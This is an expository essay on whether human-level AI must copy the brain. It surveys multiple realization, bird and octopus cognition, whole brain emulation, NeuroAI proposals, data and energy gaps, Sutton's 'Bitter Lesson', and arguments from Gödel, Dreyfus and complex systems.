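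Human and octopus eyes are also less alike in function than they seem. The philosopher Mark Couch points out that they have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, and so respond to different stimuli and at different speeds (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument). Polger and Shapiro argue that sea slugs, mice and people have several related memory capacities that psychologists can tell apart, rather than a single capacity that runs on different machinery.

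Defenders of multiple realization reply that such verdicts depend on how finely one describes the capacity. The philosopher Umut Baysan, in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, observes that if swimming is exactly what people do when they swim, we should seriously ask whether fish swim. Critics of multiple realization make the opposite complaint. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers make it look common by describing mental states loosely and brain states in minute detail. Even Polger and Shapiro have changed their minds about whether camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects are a genuine case, rejecting the claim in 2012 but accepting it by 2016.

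Different machinery can sometimes fit even a precise description. Kenneth Aizawa gives scientific examples in which a change in one component offsets a change in another, leaving the overall property exactly the same. The lift formula allows this, since a smaller wing gives the same lift if it moves fast enough.

A coarse description of human intelligence is good enough for engineers. A machine with human-level generality has to succeed at the tasks people succeed at, but it can remember and perceive in ways that psychologists would not group with ours. Polger and Shapiro's conditions are hard to meet because they require the same psychological processes as well as the same outward behaviour. The functional argument does not require the processes to be the same.

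In a later post, *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro argue that if actual cases are scarce, it should take more evidence, not less, to show that other cases are possible. They also hold, in Levin's summary, that the laws governing mental states limit how much their physical machinery can vary, especially when the states are complex. General intelligence is a very complex capacity, so there may be fewer workable designs for it than for a mousetrap. This does not mean that engineers must use neurons. Polger and Shapiro say that assuming a humanlike machine's machinery must differ relevantly from a brain begs the question. Levin replies that if electronic circuits can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the standard is so loose that the case looks like multiple realization after all.

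### Birds and octopuses

Comparisons between animals show that brains with very different layouts can have roughly the same abilities. In mammals, perception, reasoning and the control of movement involve the neocortex, a sheet of tissue that typically has six layers. Birds have no such sheet, and the corresponding region of their forebrain, the pallium, consists largely of dense clusters of neurons. According to *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago.

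Some birds are nevertheless very capable. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens are comparable to great apes in how they deal with objects and other individuals. Other researchers have found that members of the crow family make new kinds of tools, plan for future needs and reason about causes.

These results were puzzling because bird brains are so small. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues offered an explanation by counting neurons. They turned brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted a small sample and scaled up. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the subject, reports that the brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows) contained about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. Birds also had a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. The commentary suggests that the need to limit weight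 for flight favoured small, tightly packed neurons.

Parrots and mammals also distribute their neurons very differently. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that for every neuron in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium and mammals have only 0.26. So a brain can support complex behaviour with a very different allocation of neurons, and *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* concludes that complex cognition requires neither a primate nor a mammalian architecture. The same article warns against taking this to mean that species do not differ in ability.

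Bird and mammal brains are less different when examined closely. The *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) describes evidence of layers and columns in the parts of the bird pallium that process sensation. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* explains that another part of the pallium works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control. *Connectomes* describes a map of the main fibre tracts in the pigeon's forebrain. The map shows modules with functions analogous to those in people, linked through a few heavily connected hubs.

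Birds and mammals might have inherited these similarities from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. In 2025 a team led by Fernando García-Moreno reported in *Science* that similar sensory circuits develop differently in the two groups, from neurons that form at different times and in different places in the embryo. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Related studies in the same journal found that some types of neuron have changed little since the common ancestor, while others have diverged widely.

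If the circuits did evolve separately, that is good evidence that intelligence does not need a six-layered cortex. But it may also mean that only a few kinds of circuit work well, which would favour engineers who study the brain's principles.

Octopuses are a more extreme case. They and vertebrates descend from an ancestor that Shulman describes as flatworm-like, so nearly everything in their large nervous systems evolved separately from ours. An octopus has roughly half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms, which can carry out parts of a movement with little direction from the central brain. Octopuses learn quickly and can open jars to get food. A clever animal can therefore have a far less centralised nervous system than a bird or a mammal, but nobody has shown that octopuses match apes across a broad set of tests.

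Crows, octopuses and people show that evolution can arrange neurons in different ways and still produce considerable intelligence. Whether a machine without neurons could do as well is a question for people who build machines. Comparing animals can't settle it, because they all think with living cells that have much of their chemistry in common. For example, the same chain of molecular signals helps form long-term memories in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice.

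### What it would take to copy a whole brain

Engineers who do not know which features of the brain matter could try to copy every feature that might matter. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out how to do this in a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

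Like Sandberg and Bostrom, they distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

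Emulating a brain requires a map of its connections, recordings of neurons at work in a living brain, a model to run, and a real or simulated body for the model. The mapping has progressed furthest. To make a connectome, a complete map of a nervous system's connections, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. By September 2025, researchers had complete connectomes of several adult fruit flies, whose brains have about 100,000 neurons each. They had also imaged the whole brains of several zebrafish larvae and were still correcting the maps.

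The cost of mapping the connections between neurons has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 per neuron for zebrafish larvae. At the zebrafish price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. The true figure would probably be higher with present methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, which makes tracing errors harder to correct.

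Recording brain activity is further behind. Researchers can follow activity in nearly the whole brain of a zebrafish larva, and in about a million neurons of a mouse's cortex. But no method has captured every individual signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will be able to map large brains well before they can record from most of the cells in them. Researchers would then have to infer the behaviour of many neurons from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

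The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Shulman and Bostrom, citing the 2008 roadmap, say the simplest model needs about 1,000 operations per second for each neuron. A model that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically needs 1.2 million, and one that also divides the neuron into many compartments needs a thousand to ten thousand times more than that. For 86 billion neurons, the three models need roughly 10¹⁴, 10¹⁷ and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second (FLOPS). The fastest supercomputers now exceed 10¹⁸, which is enough for the first two. Researchers have already simulated networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed at which processors exchange data.

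Nobody has the measurements needed to make a simulation of that size behave like a particular brain, so it is not an emulation of anyone. The best models are of much smaller animals. Some models of the worm *C. elegans*, with a simulated body, reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Most of these models still leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

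Nobody knows how much such omissions matter. Zanichelli and colleagues want to find out by collecting detailed data on structure, activity and chemistry from the same individual worms, flies and fish, and then checking which details a faithful model needs. Early aviators copied birds closely for much the same reason. If the work succeeds, it will also help engineers who don't want to copy a brain, because they can probably leave out any detail that makes no difference to an emulation.

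## The argument for copying the brain's principles

Some researchers agree that engineers can leave out the brain's neurons and wiring, but want them to copy the principles by which it learns, remembers and chooses. The more cautious ones say this is the quickest way to reach human-level generality, while others suspect it is the only way.

### One working example

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, argue that engineers should look to the human brain for clues. There are very many possible designs for a thinking machine, they expect very few to reach human-level generality, and the brain is the only one known to work. They want to borrow at the upper two of Marr's levels (what the brain computes, and by what steps). They consider the physical machinery less relevant, and treat biological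 plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement".

They think neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and help engineers decide which existing ones deserve more work. If an algorithm performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to how the brain works, its failures so far are a poor reason to abandon it.

Much of the argument depends on workable designs being rare, which Hassabis and colleagues assume rather than show. We can't tell from one example, the brain, how many others there are. The assumption also seems to conflict with the argument from problem difficulty, which says that natural selection reached human intelligence without extraordinary luck. If a blind search could do that, good designs may not be so hard to find. The two claims could both be true if the designs that are easy to reach by gradual improvement are all brainlike. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved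 similar circuits separately, which hints that this may be the case.

Brenden Lake and colleagues, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), took their principles more from the study of the mind than from neurons. Human infants already have concepts of space, number and physical objects. People combine these concepts into mental models that they use to predict what will happen. As Hassabis and colleagues recount, Lake's group also proposed a test in which someone sees one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and must pick out new examples of it from among similar characters. People do this well, but it was difficult for AI systems of the time.

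Language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. A machine can therefore learn quickly without anyone building in an infant's concepts by hand. But these models gain this ability only after training on far more text than any person could read.

### Beavers before lawyers

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) argue that AI researchers have concentrated on the wrong abilities. Language and abstract thought are recent, whereas animals have been perceiving and moving for more than 500 million years. Zador and colleagues quote Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They conclude that building an AI that matches animals' abilities would take considerably more work than getting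 from there to human level.

They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test", which a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and move on to fish, rodents and primates, guided by recordings of each animal's movements and brain activity.

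Human-level generality does not require bodily skill, so a machine could have it and still fail every one of these tests. But Zador and colleagues value the tests mainly because passing them would require coping with new situations, as animals must. They expect the circuits that let animals do this to help with abstract problems too.

The order in which machines have acquired their abilities counts against part of this argument. Zador, Fellous and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), that language models pass professional examinations and solve open problems in mathematics, while no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Engineers evidently did not have to build an artificial mouse before they built these models. They may have been able to skip that step because they trained the models on text by people who already had an animal's knowledge of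 the world. In that case the older abilities still mattered, but the models acquired them indirectly, through the text.

The 2026 paper names three gaps that its authors think are unlikely to close through scale alone, meaning larger models with more data and computing power:

- AI systems handle the physical world badly.
- They mostly stop learning when training ends.
- They use too much energy and data.

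For the second gap, the paper suggests copying the brain's use of several memory systems. The hippocampus can store an event after one exposure, while the neocortex changes slowly as it picks up patterns across many events. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent memories and the neocortex gradually absorbs them, so new learning doesn't wipe out the old. Developers have instead given language models longer prompts and the ability to look things up. Zador and colleagues call these workarounds because they leave the model itself unchanged. A supporter of the functional argument would reply that a workaround is good enough if the system does the task as well as a person who had learned it.

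### Marblestone on rewards

The researchers above disagree about which principle matters most. Adam Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, has a "hunch" that AI researchers have neglected the cost function, which determines what a learning system is learning to do. The system's other parts are its architecture, learning algorithm and starting weights. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he says that AI researchers tend to prefer mathematically simple cost functions, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may have given the brain many specific cost functions, for different regions, that switch on at different stages of a child's development.

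He draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out knowing little and builds a model of the world. The "steering subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn responses and supplies the rewards.

It is hard to see how an inborn reward can apply to things that no ancestor ever met. In Marblestone's example, a primitive visual system detects a spider as something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the person flinches. That circuit can't process words, but another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens, and it can use everything the cortex has learned. Soon, hearing "there's a spider on your back" triggers the prediction too. In the same way, a simple inborn response to other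 people's approval could grow into embarrassment at misdescribing a famous scientist's theory on a podcast.

Some evidence supports this division. Researchers who sorted the cells of the mouse brain by type found far more variety in the steering regions than in the cortex. Marblestone takes this to mean that the steering regions contain many special-purpose circuits, while the cortex repeats a fairly uniform design. If so, the genome would need to specify only a compact learner and a list of rewards. But a count of cell types does not show what the cells do, and Marblestone says nobody yet knows how they connect.

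Marblestone's claim is weaker than the podcast's heading, which calls reward functions the brain's "secret sauce". He allows that evolution may have changed the architecture as well. He makes no strong claim that language models can't reach general intelligence, and points out that they learned language without a child's social instincts. Following Byrnes, he thinks a very capable machine could probably do without most human rewards, and that the main reason to study them is to learn how to give machines humanlike motives. So his hunch could explain how people learn so much from so little without ruling out that engineers could reach the same level of ability in another way.

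### What AI has taken from the brain

AI researchers have clearly borrowed from neuroscience several times. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons that could compute logical functions, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt proposed a way for such a network to learn. Convolutional networks came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings of single cells in the visual cortex of cats, which showed that some cells filter what the eye sees and others pool the results. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun built image-recognition networks with the same arrangement, repeated over several layers. According to Zador and colleagues, decades passed between the discovery and its wide use.

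A more recent example is experience replay, which DeepMind's deep Q-network used in learning to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to learn badly, so the program stored past moments and trained on them again later. Hassabis and colleagues, whose coworkers at DeepMind built the system, say theories of replay in the hippocampus directly inspired this method.

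With temporal-difference learning, ideas travelled in both directions. This method lets a learner improve its predictions of reward before the reward arrives. At each step it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, V(s) is the future reward it expected in its previous situation, V(s′) is the future reward it expects now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adjusts V(s) by a fraction of δ.

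Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so that V(bell) = 1, and an experimenter begins to switch on a light before the bell, with V(light) = 0 at first. When the bell follows the light, no food has arrived yet, but with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The light therefore gains value, although food has never directly followed it. Psychologists had observed this effect in animals, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in close connection with such experiments. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembled the method's prediction errors, so the algorithm helped explain the brain. More recent work, which Zador and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper, shows that dopamine signals vary more between regions than a single error would.

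With backpropagation, the influence has run mostly from AI to neuroscience. Backpropagation works out, for gradient descent, how much each weight in a network of many layers contributed to the error. Hassabis and colleagues credit neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with first seeing its importance for intelligence, but they do not say that anyone found it in a brain. It long looked biologically implausible because it seemed to need backward connections that exactly mirrored the forward ones, and because it uses errors from distant layers, whereas a synapse changes mainly in response to the two neurons it joins. AI researchers later showed that networks can learn with fixed, random backward connections, and neuroscientists now have several proposals for how a brain might approximate the algorithm.

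The transformer is a disputed case. Its central operation, attention, compares each word with the others in the text and gives more weight to the relevant ones. Zador and colleagues say that it draws on a principle of the cortex, which directs limited processing resources to the inputs that matter. The earlier 2022 paper says only that attention mechanisms in the brain "loosely inspired" such networks. The looser description fits better, because a transformer doesn't save computation in this way. The 2026 paper itself criticizes transformers for computing with billions of parameters at every step, whatever the input.

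These histories come mostly from people who want more neuroscience in AI, and they cannot show that engineers would have missed the same ideas without neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues admit that neuroscience has rarely supplied a finished solution and has more often raised a useful question or given engineers a first lead. Developers have also managed without some of the ideas that AI had borrowed successfully. Marblestone finds it "crazy" that training language models by reinforcement works without the value functions of temporal-difference learning, which earlier game-playing programs used. Zador and colleagues complain that exchange between the fields has become much rarer, but AI advanced very quickly in those same years, which is some evidence against the view that progress depends on the exchange.

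### How much a child hears and a model reads

The strongest evidence for the view is how little language people need. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, makes rough estimates of the words that reach a person, and compares them with the training data of two language models, GPT-3 and Chinchilla:

| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
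| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion tokens |

A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so tokens and words don't match exactly, but the mismatch is small compared with the gap between models and people. GPT-3 received over a thousand times as much language as the well-read adult, and Chinchilla received more than 100,000 times as much as the child in the first row. Models now typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* says that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, Frank's highest estimate for speech, 92,000 years comes to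 about 1.1 trillion words.

Frank offers three explanations, all of which may be partly right. Evolution may have given children some knowledge of objects and people, or a brain that acquires it quickly. Children also see, touch and taste the things that words refer to. And much of the language they hear comes from adults who are responding to them, often in simpler sentences. He adds that part of the gap may come from unequal tests, because researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help and to give language models complicated ones.

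These explanations have different consequences for engineers. If children learn quickly because of inborn structure, engineers have a reason to find out what that structure is and copy it. If the advantage comes from seeing and touching, an ordinary network might catch up if it had a camera and robotic hands. If it comes from conversation, the network may need a better teacher. The size of the gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the brain uses a better principle of learning.

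Researchers can compare methods more fairly by giving every model the same small amount of text. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits each model's training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Wilcox (2025) reports that models in the first round learned robust generalisations about language from this much text, but not by mechanisms a child could plausibly use. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) attributes the most consistent gains to changes in architecture and training objective, careful preparation of the text and a search for good settings.

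Many entrants have tried to imitate childhood by arranging the training text in a helpful order, usually from easy to hard. This was again the most popular approach in the 2025 round, but Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that new architectures and training objectives worked better. One winner learned by reinforcement from a larger teacher model, but models with a teacher generally scored lower than those that learned from text alone. Models that also received images remained hard to train. In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), an entrant in the 2024 round was more positive and thought that some inspiration from how people acquire language could help.

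BabyLM has so far shown that engineers can get much more out of a small amount of text, but it gives only weak evidence that imitating children is the way to do it. The entrants mostly borrowed features of childhood that parents and teachers can see, such as simple sentences and corrections, so the results provide less evidence about principles found inside the brain.

The 2025 round also showed how much of the gap remains. The organisers wanted to test models with prompts alone, without further training for each task, but found that training on so little data did not produce robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly six to twelve times the language that Frank's well-read adult has received by the age of twenty. A child who hears very little speech can still learn the rules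 of a new board game. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round, which keeps both limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Power

People also need far less energy than language models. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Zador and colleagues say training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 300 times as much. In their 2026 paper, they put the figure for a frontier language model at about 50,000 megawatt-hours, some 14,000 times the brain's twenty-year total.

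The comparison is partly unfair to the model, because developers train it once and can then run many copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning. It also leaves out the energy that living things used while the brain was evolving.

Zador and colleagues trace most of the difference in energy use to hardware. Computers keep memory and processors apart, and moving data between them takes much more energy than the arithmetic. In a brain, synapses both store information and take part in computation, and only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment. Some experimental chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, imitate the brain by computing only when a signal arrives. But they copy it at the implementational level, which Hassabis and colleagues consider less relevant. The energy gap affects whether people can afford to build and run a machine with human-level intelligence, but it is poor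 evidence that machines' abilities will fall short of a person's.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, made the opposing case in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over seventy years of AI research, search and learning, two general methods that make use of growing computing power, had far outperformed methods that relied on human insight. Researchers who put their own understanding of a problem into a program usually made progress at first, but the program then stopped improving, and a simpler one with more computation overtook it.

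Sutton gave examples from several fields. Chess researchers had tried to capture how strong players think, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Go programs followed a similar course about twenty years later, using learning from self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton advised researchers to stop building in the contents of minds, which he thought hopelessly complex, and to build in only the methods that can discover such contents.

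The essay interprets history, and its examples mostly come from fields where success was easy to score and where methods could use more computation as computers became cheaper. Language models are a mixed case. They have improved with scale, as Sutton would expect, but they learn from an immense amount of human knowledge. Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that this is a strength, because a machine that learns from what people have written avoids the enormous computation needed to rediscover it. Sutton thinks language models are on the wrong path.

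### Where the predictions differ

A principle of the brain that is general enough to work at any scale would satisfy both sides. Sutton mainly objects to building in knowledge about particular subjects, such as rules for judging a chess position. Temporal-difference learning came from research on animals, but it contains no such knowledge and benefits from more computing power. Convolution, which Sutton lists among the few ideas still built into modern vision systems, came from research on the visual cortex.

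Marblestone's proposal conflicts more directly with Sutton's essay. Separate rewards for friendship, eye contact and avoiding spiders are the kind of detailed content that Sutton warns engineers against writing by hand. But natural selection found them by blind trial and error, so engineers might use a search to find useful rewards too. Marblestone similarly suggests that simple algorithms may "get you anything if you do it enough".

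Researchers can test this disagreement by increasing the computing power. If Sutton is right, a design with more of the brain's structure built in may lead at first, but will lose its advantage as plainer designs get more computation. If the brain's principles are essential, the advantage should last, or the plainer designs should stop improving. BabyLM has tested this only on a small scale. In 2024, models that went over the same text more times did better, so the organisers limited the number of passes the following year. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found that performance did not completely follow the amount of computation, so better ideas may also help.

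The sides also disagree about what larger versions of today's systems will be able to do. A robot that could cook in any kitchen after more of the current kind of training would count heavily against the 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues, as would a language model that kept learning from its work for years without any new form of memory. They give no firm date for their prediction. They accept that scaling may well continue to bring gains, and say their research will be needed whether the current approach levels off in three years or fifteen.

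The supply of data may determine whether developers need to copy the brain's principles sooner than the supply of computing power does. Frank warns that developers could run out of good text. If machines can generate useful experience for themselves, as game-playing programs do by playing against themselves, more computation can make up for inefficient learning. In fields with few examples and no quick way to check an answer, machines can't do this, so developers will have to make them learn more from less data, and the brain is the best example they have of how to do that.

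## The argument that intelligence needs a living brain or body

Researchers who want engineers to copy the brain's principles still expect those principles to work in a computer. Other critics think no program can reach human-level generality, because programs will always lack something that living brains or bodies have. Some point to mathematical insight, others to bodily skill or to a kind of complexity that equations can't describe. If any of them is right, evolution's success is poor evidence that software can reach human-level intelligence, because natural selection built minds out of living matter.

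### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that a theorem of mathematical logic proves that minds are not machines. The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, concerns formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms, or starting assumptions, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. The argument goes as follows:

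1. For any consistent formal system that includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, Gödel showed how to write a formula, G, which in effect means "G has no proof in this system".
2. If G had a proof, the system could verify that the proof exists, and so could also prove the opposite of G. A consistent system cannot do this, so G has no proof in it.
3. G is therefore true, because that is what it states.
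4. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. With enough paper, someone could write them down as axioms and rules, so whatever the machine can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system.
5. Every consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has its own G, which it cannot produce as true.
6. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this G is true.
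7. Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

A programmer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine is a different formal system and has a new G. A rule for adding such formulas automatically does not help, because the rule becomes part of the system. Turing had already objected that a person can defeat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replies that this is enough, because the question is whether any single machine could match a mind.

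Penrose later revived the argument and combined it with his hypothesis about quantum processes in the brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if the argument is correct, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

### Knowing that one is consistent

Critics mostly attack the sixth step. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove this too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. If human reasoning followed such a system, people could not prove from within it that their reasoning was consistent, and they would be no better off than the machine.

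Lucas knew of this objection from the logician Hartley Rogers. He also discusses Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas admits that people contradict themselves, but he regards these contradictions as mistakes. In an inconsistent formal system every statement can be proved, whereas people refuse to assert just anything and give up a claim when they notice that it conflicts with another. He adds that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of a system's consistency inside the system itself. A mind can argue informally for its own consistency, and he thinks it has to assume that it is consistent if thought is to be possible at all.

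This is a good defence of the view that people are roughly consistent, but the argument also requires the person to know that one particular formal system, which supposedly captures all human mathematical reasoning, contains no hidden contradiction. Mathematicians can be confident that a small, familiar system is consistent, but nobody could be confident about a system as complicated as a human brain, which is the only case that matters to the argument. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory turned out to be inconsistent, although it had seemed to be common sense.

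A machine could also come to believe in its own consistency as people do, on informal evidence and without certainty. Lucas considers machines that provisionally adopt unproved statements and drop them if they cause trouble. He answers that the rules for adopting them would form a larger system with its own G. But here too, a person can see that the new G is true only by knowing that the larger system is consistent.

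Even a sound version of the argument would not rule out human-level generality, because a machine can have that and still fail at some tasks. Lucas calls the question that the machine cannot answer "rather niggling". He accepts that machines may outdo minds in nearly all respects. He also accepts that engineers can build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mindlike behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate every piece.

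In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Selmer Bringsjord tried to draw a stronger conclusion from classes of computing power. He placed people in a class above every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and AI systems in the class below. Chalmers sees little reason to put people in the higher class, and he denies that such classes measure intelligence. If people are in the lower class, it includes mice, apes and Einstein, and may have plenty of room for greater intelligence than Einstein's. He adds that the limits on Turing machines apply to what a computer can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could also observe and manipulate other natural processes might direct the assembly of a more powerful kind of machine.

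### Dreyfus on skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI of his day, in which programmers tried to write down the facts and rules behind intelligent behaviour. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people understand the world mainly through practical dealings with it.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later used learning to drive as an example. A beginner changes gear at a speed the instructor sets. An experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the slope and the weight of the load, usually without thinking about any rule. A programmer could add rules for slopes and loads, but these would have exceptions too. The program would also need rules for deciding which rule applied, and more rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and shared customs make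 some features of a situation stand out as important. For example, a cook who smells burning looks at the pan without first considering whether the colour of the tiles matters.

Much of this criticism does not apply to neural networks, because no one writes their rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. A computer running a network does follow exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. They do not describe faces, just as the chemistry of a driver's nerves does not describe driving. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work in a similar way. His objection to written rules is therefore as much an argument for learning machines as against AI.

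Dreyfus still doubted that networks would generalise as people do, because any set of examples is compatible with many generalisations, and a network may learn one that no person would. In the introduction to the book's 1992 edition, he argued that a network would generalise like a person only if it shared people's sense of what matters, and that this would require humanlike needs and a humanlike body.

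Language models have weakened this argument. They have no bodies or hunger, but they can discuss a burning pan sensibly because they have picked up much of the human sense of relevance from text. They may still lack knowledge that people never put into words, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe peach. That would prevent human-level generality only if abstract thinking depended on such knowledge and text could not make up for the lack of it.

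### Bodies and culture

Awret summarises related objections from several contributors to the symposium. Heylighen thinks the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment, and that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable. He also doubts that anyone can simulate human senses, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. Greenfield considers consciousness crucial for understanding and "wisdom", and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasises culture.

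Chalmers answers that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can provide them. They could put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and social surroundings. He replies to Greenfield that his own argument does not equate intelligence with processing information. Even if intelligence is defined as understanding, evolution still produced it.

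The reply shows that human-level AI would still be possible if intelligence needed a body, but it might take much more computation or time. Chalmers acknowledges that simulating the surroundings as well may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. Real robots don't need simulated surroundings, but they learn at the speed of the physical world. A robot learning to cook has to wait for each pan to heat up, while a Go program can play a vast number of games against itself in a day.

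### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and answers their critics. Landgrebe and Smith start by distinguishing complex systems from systems whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Complex systems, including the human organism, evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what the human organism does.

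The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But over many rounds a single player wins about half the time, so the typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent. After two rounds, a player who starts with £100 has a 25 per cent chance of having £225, a 50 per cent chance of having £90 and a 25 per cent chance of having £36. The average is £110.25, but three players in four can be expected to lose money.

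Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are far less regular than this gamble. They think this undermines machine learning. Training reduces a network's average error on past cases, but statistical theory guarantees similar results on future cases only if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of situation in the same proportions. In human life the distribution keeps changing, so low error in training does not guarantee low error on future cases.

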